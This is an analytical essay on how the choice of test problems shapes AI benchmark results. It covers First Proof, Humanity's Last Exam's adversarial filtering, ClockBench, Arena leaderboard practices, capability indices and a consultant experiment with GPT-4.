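Before the second round, the problems' authors tried them on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit. The organizers wanted to avoid problems with a standard solution or a nearly identical proof in print. They dropped two candidates, one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and the other because a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. None of these models solved any of the ten remaining problems.

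Dropping two problems after the preliminary test makes the set harder for AI than a typical batch of unpublished lemmas, and it affects some systems more than others. The Princeton team's harness, Momus, ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had already failed on every problem in the set. GPT-5.5 Pro, which powered the other three entries, was not in the preliminary test, though close relatives of it were. The effect on the ranking was probably small. Momus got a passing result on one problem and GPT-5.5 Pro on five. Even if Momus had solved both dropped problems and GPT-5.5 Pro neither, GPT-5.5 Pro would still have led five to three.

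The instructions to contributors may have affected the scores more. The organizers asked for problems that require a "nonstandard insight", whereas many of the lemmas that mathematicians need are routine. Richard Schwartz wrote problem 2 so that a model couldn't simply apply the results of one of his earlier papers. Three systems solved it anyway by adapting that paper's proof to the new setting. A mathematician who wants help with routine lemmas can probably expect a higher success rate than First Proof measured.

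### Results by system

First Proof (2026) published the results of a third round on 14 October. This time the referees could give negative scores, to encourage systems to leave a problem blank instead of submitting a wrong answer. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the number of correct answers for all five systems.

| Round | System | Main model | Solved, out of 10 | Cost |
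|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| June | UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| June | GPT-5.5 Pro alone | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| June | Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 | $1,888 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 |
| October | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 | — |
| October | Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | — |
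| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | About $2,000 |

In June, errors in OpenAI's service stopped ProofCouncil from submitting an answer to problem 6. GPT-5.5 Pro solved that problem alone, so Abouzaid and colleagues think it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved it too and scored seven. Technical faults also disrupted Momus. In October, Siege solved 30 percent of the problems but 60 percent of those it answered, because it declined to answer five.

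Because the systems attempted the same problems, the table shows how much a harness adds to a model. In June, UCLA's harness cost 41 times as much as GPT-5.5 Pro alone and solved the same five problems. In October, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra alone, at 52 times the cost. MerLean, which also used Astra, solved three fewer.

It is harder to say how much AI improved between the two rounds. OpenAI's model scored five in the first and seven in the second, but the second round used different problems with longer proofs and a different scoring system. With only ten problems in each round, a change of two could easily be due to chance.

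The second round also gives unusually good evidence that human effort is a poor guide to difficulty for AI, because the authors recorded their working times before any system was tested. Problem 6 came out of four or five months of serious work by two mathematicians, and GPT-5.5 Pro solved it for $11. Problem 4 took Larry Guth about two weeks, using a third of his working time, and no system came close to a full proof. *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026) reports that Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, said the unsolved problems may have been further from the published literature and were not necessarily harder.

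### What fixed rules can and can't repair

Tao listed four shortcomings, and Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth. People rarely test different models on the same problems, so nobody knows which model is best or when AI first became able to solve them. Fixed rules solve this and much of the trouble with reporting and costs. Epoch AI published all 66 of Astra's failures in the benchmark run, the price of each success and the scores of four models that solved nothing.

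Fixed rules don't make one set of problems representative of another. Astra solved 3 percent of Bloom's conjectures and 70 percent of the problems in First Proof's third round. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, it also scored 98 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, an earlier benchmark of very hard problems with known answers. Each test can be fair to the models that take it and still give a very different impression of what Astra can do. The differences come largely from whether the testers chose famous conjectures that nobody had solved, short lemmas that somebody had just proved, or questions with definite, known answers.

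All of these tests also give the model a finished question, so its ability to come up with one doesn't affect the scores. In much of research mathematics, finding the right question is harder than answering it. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it "often much more difficult" to discover the statements of crucial lemmas than to prove them. Abouzaid and colleagues have no concrete proposal yet for testing whether AI can come up with interesting conjectures.

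Bloom expects that every mathematician interested in Erdős problems would choose a different set of 68. Epoch AI could find out how much the choice affects the results by asking a second mathematician for a list and running the same five models on it, at a cost of about $20,000 per model.

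## Tests made of tasks that models fail

A tester who keeps only the questions that models get wrong makes a model look weaker than it is, just as a developer who announces only solved problems makes it look stronger. Several well-known AI tests choose their questions more or less this way. First Proof's organizers dropped two problems after a preliminary test on AI models, but other testers run a similar check on every question and keep only those the models fail.

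### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, from mathematics to classical ballet. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI built it because leading models were already scoring above 90 percent on MMLU, an older academic test. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, describe the selection process:

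1. A specialist wrote a question with one short, checkable answer. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, and the organizers offered $500,000 in prizes.
2. Software put the question to four leading models of the time: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Questions without images also went to o1-mini and o1-preview.
3. If any model answered correctly, the question was out. Multiple-choice questions could survive one right answer, to allow for a lucky guess.
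4. Reviewers with graduate degrees assessed the remaining questions in two rounds, and organizers and expert reviewers approved the final set.

Humanity's Last Exam reports more than 70,000 attempts to write questions that AI would fail, of which about 13,000 stumped the models. In the other 81 percent, the models did too well for the question to qualify. Some of those attempts were probably reworded versions of the same question. Reviewers could accept a question below graduate level if the models had failed it, so the exam contains some questions that are hard mainly for AI.

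When Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) came out in January 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1 percent, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6 percent and o1 8.0 percent. The highest score was 13.4 percent, by o3-mini on the questions without images. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options. If they all had exactly five, someone who guessed on those and left the rest blank would score almost 5 percent on average. Four of the eight models tested scored lower than that. Phan and colleagues write that the low scores are "partially by design".

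Scores have since risen quickly. In June 2025 they were all still below 30 percent, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 reached 59.0 percent without tools, according to R&D World (2026). Anthropic's later Claude Fable 5.1 reached 60.9 percent, or 65.0 percent with tools, according to Vellum. These figures come from Anthropic, but independent ones are similar. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5 percent on the text-only questions, while Anthropic reported 57.8 percent.

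Even these higher scores can make models seem less capable than they are. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 41.4 percent on HLE without tools. That same month, GPT-5.5 Pro, a closely related model, proved five of the ten unpublished research results in First Proof's second round. Someone who had seen only the HLE score would probably not have expected that.

### Earlier experiments on adversarial filtering

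Choosing test questions by whether a model fails them is called *adversarial filtering*. In 2018 researchers used it to build SWAG, a multiple-choice test of common sense, and a year later they used stronger models as filters to build HellaSwag.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* examined what such filters do to a test, using an algorithm called AFLite. AFLite starts from one model's internal representation of each question. It trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, removes the questions that enough of them get right, and repeats this on the rest. The researchers filtered four existing tests with each of 18 models in turn, then gave every filtered test to all 18.

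Filtering made the tests much harder for almost every model. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45 percent, and guessing would give about 33 percent. The models' ranking also depended on which model did the filtering. Some of this was probably noise, because when every model scores between 35 and 45 percent, a few lucky answers can move one of them several places.

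Nearly every model ranked several places lower when a model with the same base had filtered the test, and noise doesn't explain the drop. When people wrote questions to fool a particular model, that model also seemed to do worst. RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on two rounds of a test called ANLI that were written to fool it, while most other models scored close to chance.

The largest of these models had only 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the results may not carry over to HLE in detail. Grok 2 was not used to filter HLE's questions and still scored only 3.0 percent, so the questions were hard for AI in general. But o3-mini's lead over o1 may be partly because o1 was used in the filter and o3-mini was not.

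The 2021 experiments also found that the five people who had labelled each MNLI question agreed less often on the questions that survived a strong filter. HLE's filter could similarly favour questions with wrong official answers, because a model that gives the right answer to such a question is marked wrong. If 3 percent of the 70,000 attempts had wrong official answers and the models "failed" all of them, those 2,100 attempts would make up 16 percent of the 13,000 that passed the filter.

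HLE's reviewers could catch some of these errors, but the organizers didn't expect them to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. After further checks and corrections, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagree with 15.4 percent of the public answers. A model that always gave those experts' answers would score about 85 percent, so a score of 65 percent is closer to the practical maximum than it looks. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since checked and revised the questions.

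### Tasks that people find easy

Other testers look for tasks that almost anyone can do but AI can't. Alek Safar's ClockBench tests whether models can read analog clocks. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* describes clock reading as trivial for humans and a struggle for current models. The test has 180 clock designs and four questions about each. A model has to give the time or recognise that it is impossible, add or subtract time, rotate a hand by a given angle, and convert the time to another time zone.

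People scored 90.7 percent at reading analogue clocks. Among the older models on the leaderboard, GPT-4o scored 5 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 18.9 percent, and Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL 39.4 percent, the highest score listed there. Agarwal (2026), in *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time*, reports that the best score by April 2026 was 50.6 percent, by GPT-5.4 High. Newer models may well do better.

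The ClockBench leaderboard looks very different from a ranking by general ability. GPT-5 Pro scored 11.1 percent, while GPT-5 Chat, a model meant for quick conversation, scored 32.8 percent. The version of Qwen 3-VL that reasons at length before answering scored 14.4 percent, 25 points below the version that doesn't.

Salesforce, a business software company, took a similar approach to verbal puzzles in *Jagged Intelligence in the Enterprise*, which introduced SIMPLE, a set of 225 questions meant to be easy for people but hard for AI to answer reliably. In one question, a man has to take a fox, a chicken and a sack of corn across a river. In the well-known riddle, the boat holds only one of them at a time, but here it holds all three, so he needs only one crossing. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini gave the usual solution with several crossings.

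SIMPLE consists of questions that Salesforce expected at least 10 percent of high school students to solve, given an hour, a pen and unlimited paper. Salesforce didn't measure how well people actually do on them. A question that 90 percent of students fail could qualify, although Salesforce says most are easier. The company tested models from GPT-4 to o3-mini and found that scores improved by roughly 30 percent when models began to reason before answering. The best score was still lower than on the other school-level tests it looked at.

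Salesforce presents SIMPLE as relevant to business, where many tasks are commonplace and reliability matters more than advanced mathematics. But altered riddles and matchstick puzzles don't represent office work well. A model may answer an altered riddle with the standard answer to the original and still process ordinary invoices correctly, because the invoices aren't designed to resemble something else.

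### Why scores rise so quickly

The best HLE score rose from 13 to 61 percent in less than two years. A rise like this on a test made of tasks that models failed can come from regression to the mean, training aimed at the published weakness, or general improvement.

Regression to the mean happens because some of the original failures were bad luck. The four main filter models got nearly all of HLE's questions wrong when contributors submitted them. They scored between 2.7 and 8.0 percent on the finished test, so regression raised their scores by at most about eight points. Regression also happens only once, so we would expect o1 to score about 8 percent again on a third run. It therefore can't explain a rise that continued for another year and a half.

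Luck probably matters even less for ClockBench, because Safar describes a task that models find hard and doesn't mention filtering individual questions. Luck mostly averages out over a whole test. Even if we count only the 180 clocks, a score of 5 percent has a standard error of less than two percentage points.

A developer can also train a model on the weakness that a test has revealed. Training on the published questions may teach the model little beyond the answers, while training on a skill such as reading clocks may improve that skill but perhaps no other. In an experiment that VentureBeat describes in its report on Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, researchers trained models on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models improved only on familiar kinds of clock and still failed on distorted dials and thinner hands.

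General improvement should raise scores on many tasks, including ones that no developer was aiming at. Three comparisons help to separate the causes:

| Cause of the rise | Old model, run again on the same questions | New model against old, on unpublished questions of the same kind | New model against old, on related tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression to the mean | Higher score | No gain | No gain |
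| Training on the published questions | No change | Little or no gain | Little or no gain |
| Training on the skill | No change | Gain | Little gain |
| General improvement | No change | Gain | Gain |

HLE's organizers kept some questions private and collected a second private set from people who contributed after the release, so they can compare a model's scores on public and private questions. If a new model scored 60 percent on the public questions and 40 percent on equally hard private ones, the likely reason would be that it had trained on the public questions.

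Models with web access can also look up answers during the test. A summary of Anthropic's HLE runs, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, describes how the company blocked websites known to discuss the questions, had another model review the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if the model had found it on such a site. These steps protect the scores of models tested with tools from looked-up answers, but not from answers that were in a model's training data.

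Most of the rise on HLE probably reflects general improvement. Models got much better at many other things over roughly the same period, including research mathematics. On MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, VentureBeat reports a rise from 17 percent in 2024 to about 65 percent in early 2026. For SIMPLE, Salesforce ran older models on questions it had just put together, so training on the published set can't explain the gain from reasoning. In one case, o3-mini got a question wrong after 34 seconds but got it right after 49 seconds on a higher setting.

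The cause of a rise in scores is harder to identify for ClockBench. Safar keeps the full set of clocks private, which makes training on the exact questions unlikely. But the strongest reasoning models did worse than simpler ones, so a rise could easily come from better training on images, or on clocks in particular. Testing the same models on pressure gauges and kitchen scales would help show which.

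### What tests of failures are good for

The main argument for such tests is that easy questions stop distinguishing between models once they all solve them. Suppose a test has 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones. Two models solve all the easy questions, but the first solves 60 of the hard ones and the second solves 30. Their overall scores are 96 and 93 percent, so they look about equal. On a test with only the hard questions, they would score 60 and 30 percent, and that test would cost a tenth as much to run.

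Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express this as a formula. A question's power to separate the best models is

φ(θ − c) × (1 − z),

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z runs from 0 to 1 according to how far the question has leaked or developers have trained for it. The function φ is largest when θ equals c. A question that every model solves is useless for ranking them, and so is one that every model fails.

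By this measure, HLE was not very informative when it was new. Phan and colleagues warned that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. HLE separated models much better in June 2026, when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 41.4, 49.8 and 59.0 percent without tools. The standard error of each score is only about one point because the test has 2,500 questions. But z is likely to rise the longer the questions are public, so a fixed test can lose its value before models solve all of it.

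These tests also reveal real faults and sometimes show where they occur. The Decoder reported that when models read a clock correctly, they almost always got the follow-up calculations right. The weakness was therefore in reading the image, and more practice at arithmetic would not have fixed it.

A low score on a test made of tasks that models fail is good evidence of a weakness, just as one solved problem is good evidence of an ability. If the questions stay fixed and secret, later scores can also show whether the weakness is shrinking. But readers can't use the score to estimate how often a model succeeds at ordinary work, because the testers deliberately left out what it does well.

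A test made of tasks that models fail is also a poor way to compare AI with people. Phan and colleagues describe the low HLE scores as a significant gap between models and human experts, but they removed the questions that models could answer and kept those that most experts would fail. A test of questions that specialists got wrong and models got right would show the opposite gap. ClockBench is a fairer comparison because people took it too, though it covers only clocks. A factory that wants AI to read its dials should take ClockBench's 50.6 percent seriously and test newer models on its own equipment. A law firm can learn almost nothing from that figure about how well AI would summarise contracts.

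## What published benchmark scores show about uneven ability

Few people run AI tests themselves. Most see the scores a developer lists when it announces a model, or the model's place on a public leaderboard. Researchers also combine published scores to estimate how capable models are and how uneven their abilities are. Both groups depend on someone else's choice of which scores to publish.

### Which scores developers announce

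*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 major developers mentioned when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2 percent appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5 percent appeared for only one model. The most common, the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, appeared in 46.8 percent of the announcements studied, while the fifteenth most common appeared in 16 percent. Someone comparing two developers' models will often find few tests that both developers have reported.

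Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7 percent of announcements presented it that way. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI changed its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Tests of general knowledge can also be narrow. GPQA Diamond, one of the most widely used, is 47 percent chemistry, 43 percent physics and 10 percent biology.

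Baack and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks in these announcements work less as standard measuring tools than as "flexible narrative devices" for telling a story of progress. They have strong evidence that developers report different tests, but weaker evidence about why. Developers rarely list the tests they ran and left out, so outsiders can't count how often they omitted one because of a poor score. They may also have innocent reasons for reporting different tests, since a model that generates images needs different tests from one that writes code, and an announcement can't include a benchmark released after it. The study also leaves out model cards, the technical documents that accompany many releases.

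Developers can mislead readers just by choosing which test results to publish. Suppose two equally good models take the same 20 tests and each wins ten. If each developer publishes only the results for the tests its model won, both models will appear to lead on everything, even though every published score is correct.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

A leaderboard run by a third party should be harder to influence. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which, like chess ratings, estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses and its opponents' strength.

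Developers don't choose the prompts, but some could choose which of their models received a public rating. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let developers test several unreleased versions of a model at the same time without publishing all the results. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting the site's separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten, and academic laboratories tested none. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site, as they acknowledge.

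Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model to see how much a developer could gain from multiple submissions. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. They also simulated testing many versions, but their paper reports the results inconsistently. The gain is about 100 points for ten versions in the summary of findings, but about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text.

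Arena replied that these simulated gains came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions' ratings vary. It calculated that a developer that tests 50 versions gains only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrinks to zero as new visitors vote on the released model. Arena added that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped.

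The ratings' margins of error did overlap. Each was about 20 points, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a developer can benefit from such chance differences by keeping only the version with the highest rating. Arena's figure of 11 points implies a margin of only about 10 points per rating. With the experiment's wider margin, the highest-rated of 27 equally good versions would on average be rated about 20 points too high.

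New votes remove this kind of luck, but developers still gain an advantage by picking a version that Arena's voters actually prefer. Arena considers this a good thing because it helps developers find their best model. However, the voters' favourite may be no better at anything else. When Singh and colleagues trained a model partly on data from the site, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, while its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters.

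Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the rating "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. This addresses luck, but it doesn't reveal how the withdrawn versions scored. Willison was disappointed that Arena's response didn't address this, since the unpublished scores would help people judge how well each company builds models. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time.

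### The case for one number

With developers reporting different tests, it is hard to compare models directly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to put them all on one scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on a single capability value for the model and two values for the benchmark:

predicted score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

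Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3, GPT-4o, with an estimated capability of 1.77, should score 33 percent, and GPT-5, at 2.65, 88 percent.

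Nobody knows these values in advance, so a computer estimates them together. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimise the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so Ho and colleagues fix the WinoGrande benchmark at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

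The analysis uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. It can still compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this approach to a growing collection of scores, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150. It is based on item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index now also uses Bayesian modelling, which gives a range of plausible values instead of a single best fit. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the scores they report. To reduce the effect, it runs some tests itself and takes other scores from independent leaderboards, which report results whether good or bad.

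A single number can capture much of how models perform across benchmarks. When Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models, the median correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, though a later paragraph on the same page swaps these two figures. The capability values from the *Rosetta Stone* method explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of *time horizon*, a measure based on how long people take to do the tasks a model can complete. The median single benchmark explained 62 percent.

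A common scale can also be used to measure a selection effect that makes AI look weaker. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined academic papers that tested language models and found that the median paper used models 10.45 ECI points below the best one available at the time. That is more than half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The exact gap is uncertain because they had to estimate most of the testing dates. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. People may therefore underestimate current models if they read only journals, or overestimate them if they read only developers' announcements.

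### The case for a profile

Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe a model, and their data contain exceptions. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Google's Gemini models did better.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for patterns in benchmark scores using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for the most variation. The largest component gives every benchmark a positive weight and accounts for about half of the variation. The second gives positive weight to tasks in which a model operates a computer or works through many steps, and negative weight to vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on the second component were all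 versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

This second component was only borderline significant, and the remaining ones looked like noise. But the analysis may understate real differences between models. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled them in using the scores of similar models, which tends to make the data look more regular than they are.

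Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and recalculates a model's capability using only the benchmarks in that field. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude had a higher index for software than overall and a lower one for mathematics. The weakness in mathematics may be fading, since the mathematics indices of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general indices.

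Google DeepMind's proposal for measuring jaggedness compares models with people instead of with other models. Morris and colleagues list how many standard deviations a model is above or below the human average on each task, and call this list its *jaggedness profile*. The jaggedness index summarises how widely these values vary.

A tester must first decide which tasks belong in the profile. Morris and colleagues consider three ways to do this. A list of cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, can have as few as ten or twenty entries, but a high score for "reasoning" may not carry over to actual work. Practical skills such as coding and writing mean more to users, but one European catalogue lists about 14,000 of them. A tester could also use records of what people do with AI, though these change as the technology and the economy change.

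The choice of people to compare the models with matters just as much. In the example with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the average rose from 0.49 to 1.38 standard deviations above the human average and the unevenness index fell, so the newer model was both better and more even. But the mathematics task compares the models with experts, while the visual puzzles compare them with people in general. If the mathematics task used average adults instead, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably reach the cap of 3 standard deviations on it, which would raise the model's index from 1.50 to about 2.

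The index is also a single number, so unlike the profile, it doesn't show which tasks to trust a model with. A model that was strong at puzzles and weak at mathematics could have exactly the same index as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### How both can be right

Scores on different tests can rise together even when every model is very uneven. Here are invented scores for four generations of a model:

| | Mathematics test | Clock-reading test |
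|---|---|---|
| First generation | 20% | 5% |
| Second generation | 50% | 15% |
| Third generation | 80% | 30% |
| Fourth generation | 95% | 50% |

Both tests rank the four models in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1, but each model is far better at mathematics than at reading clocks. One capability value per model can still fit these scores closely, because the fitting procedure gives the clock test a higher difficulty. Epoch AI notes that its method reflects how hard tasks are for AI on average, not how hard they are for people. A weakness that all models share therefore appears as a difficult benchmark in the ECI and as a low point in every model's DeepMind profile. The high correlations don't contradict the claim that AI is jagged compared with people.

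The correlations are better evidence against large differences between one model and another, but they probably overstate that case too. Epoch AI warns that correlations tend to be higher when the models span many years. One of its data sets runs from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two the same way. A company choosing between current leading models needs to know how closely test results agree for models of similar ability.

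The benchmarks are also hand-picked. Epoch AI looks for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet solved. Even so, its general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, and it had to add 34 to build a separate index for that field. A model could be exceptionally good or bad at cybersecurity, and its score on the general index would hardly change.

Choosing widely used benchmarks may also strengthen the correlations, because developers work to improve their scores on them. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why scores rise together. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are unrelated, but developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Published scores look much the same either way.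 A task that no developer had worked on would reveal the difference, because the general index should predict scores on it if the deep explanation is right.

Outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so it is hard to find a task that models weren't trained on. ClockBench may come close, and GPT-5 Pro did far worse on it than GPT-5 Chat. But people noticed clock reading because leading models were bad at it, so it isn't a typical untrained task. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks generally attract more attention when top models score poorly on them. A fairer test would use a list of unusual tasks chosen before anyone knew how models would do on them.

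### The Capability Frontier

Benchmark averages can also hide differences on individual questions. If a single score fully described a model's ability, the highest-scoring model would have the best chance of answering each question correctly, and switching to another model would never help. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured how much switching could help. Most of them work at Martian, which develops software for routing requests to different models, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.

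Researchers ran 21 models ten times on each question in 16 benchmarks. They then calculated the accuracy of an imaginary *oracle* that always picks the model with the highest true chance of success on each question. The oracle made 54 percent fewer errors on average than the top single model on each benchmark. On MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculations, accuracy rose from 70.5 to 86.4 percent. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which models carry out tasks on a computer, it rose only from 40.8 to 49.0 percent.

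Part of the apparent gain from choosing the best model for each question is luck. If all 21 models had a 50 percent chance on a question, the luckiest would still get about eight of its ten runs right, and a naive calculation would credit the oracle with 80 percent. Fowler and colleagues correct for this by checking how the oracle's estimated accuracy falls as they include more runs per model, then extending the curve to an unlimited number of runs. In its simplest form, the curve is

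estimated accuracy = a + b/Gᵏ,

where G is the number of runs, k determines how quickly the luck fades, and a is the accuracy that would remain with unlimited runs. This simple curve fits well only from about 50 runs, so they used a more flexible version for their ten. They also checked the method on artificial data where they knew the right answer.

The correction lowered the oracle's accuracy from 89.4 to 88.8 percent on average, but by 4.5 points on BigCodeBench. Extrapolating a curve from ten runs is risky, though a moderate error would still leave most of the gain. Real differences between models on individual questions therefore seem common, even though the models' average scores rise and fall together.

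The 54 percent figure depends on the averaging method. It is the mean of 16 percentage reductions in errors, so a benchmark with hardly any errors left counts as much as one with many. On TruthfulQA, accuracy rose from 98.8 to 99.5 percent, which counts as a 57 percent reduction. Across all 16 benchmarks, the top models' average accuracy was 82.4 percent and the oracle's was 88.8 percent, which means the oracle made about 36 percent fewer errors. Five of the benchmarks are versions of the same programming test in different languages, and counting them as one would lower the 54 percent to about 48.

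The larger figure in the paper's subtitle, *Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance*, comes from adding repeated runs. Every model answers each question ten times, and a perfect judge picks out a correct answer if any of the 210 is right. Average accuracy rises by about 13 percentage points to 95.2 percent, and errors fall by 82 percent on average. The subtitle is misleading because 82 percent is the reduction in errors, not the share of performance that benchmarks miss. This method costs an average of $9.34 per question, excluding any cost for the judge, compared with 17 cents for the top single model.

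No user can make the oracle's choices, and Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that the frontier "is not a deployment strategy". To pick the best model for a question in advance, a user would have to know each model's chance of answering it correctly, and Fowler and colleagues could estimate those chances only because they had the answers. To pick the right answer afterwards, a user would need a checker as reliable as Lean is for proofs, and most questions don't have one.

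A user can still get part of the gain by learning which models are better at which kinds of task. Fowler and colleagues cite earlier results in which GPT-4-base scored 97.0 percent on genetics questions, against 92.0 percent for Med-PaLM 2, a medical model. On professional medicine, Med-PaLM 2 scored higher, with 95.2 percent to GPT-4-base's 93.8. A clinic with both models could send genetics questions to GPT-4-base and general medical questions to Med-PaLM 2 without knowing any of the answers. It couldn't have worked this out from a single medical score for each model.

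## Experiments and records from real work

In the 2023 experiment that gave the jagged frontier its name, management consultants used AI on realistic assignments. Since then, other researchers have bought finished projects from freelancers and used them to test AI agents, and OpenAI has published figures on how often its agents complete the research tasks its staff give them. This evidence is closer to ordinary work than most benchmarks are, but people still chose the tasks. The researchers chose them in the experiment, the test's builders and the freelancers in the freelance test, and the staff at OpenAI.

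### Consultants with GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) describes an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Each consultant first did a task without AI, to measure their starting level, and was then randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first group continued without AI. The second could use GPT-4, the most capable model available at the time. The third could use GPT-4 and also received videos and documents on how to write good prompts.

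About half the consultants worked through 18 small tasks on inventing a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing up the market and drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more tasks and worked 25.1 percent faster than those without AI. Graders rated their answers about 5.8 on average on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.4 for the consultants without AI.

The other half advised a hypothetical company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that seemed complete and interview notes with details that changed the answer. The right brand was chosen by 84.5 percent of the consultants without AI, 70.6 percent of those with GPT-4, and 60 percent of those with GPT-4 and the prompting advice. The gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but their average drop of 19 percentage points from the group without AI almost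 certainly isn't.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues deliberately built the brand case so that GPT-4 would struggle without a lot of human guidance. They started from the kind of case BCG uses in job interviews, tried their tasks out in advance and revised them several times. Because the case was designed this way, the result shows that GPT-4 made skilled people perform worse on at least one realistic consulting task, but not whether such tasks made up 1 percent of a consultant's work or 40 percent. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that having only one such task is a limitation.

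The researchers also selected the shoe tasks, though this is easier to overlook. They checked beforehand that GPT-4 could produce useful, high-quality answers to them from simple prompts. A firm would therefore be mistaken to expect its consultants to work 25 percent faster all week, or to be wrong 19 percentage points more often.

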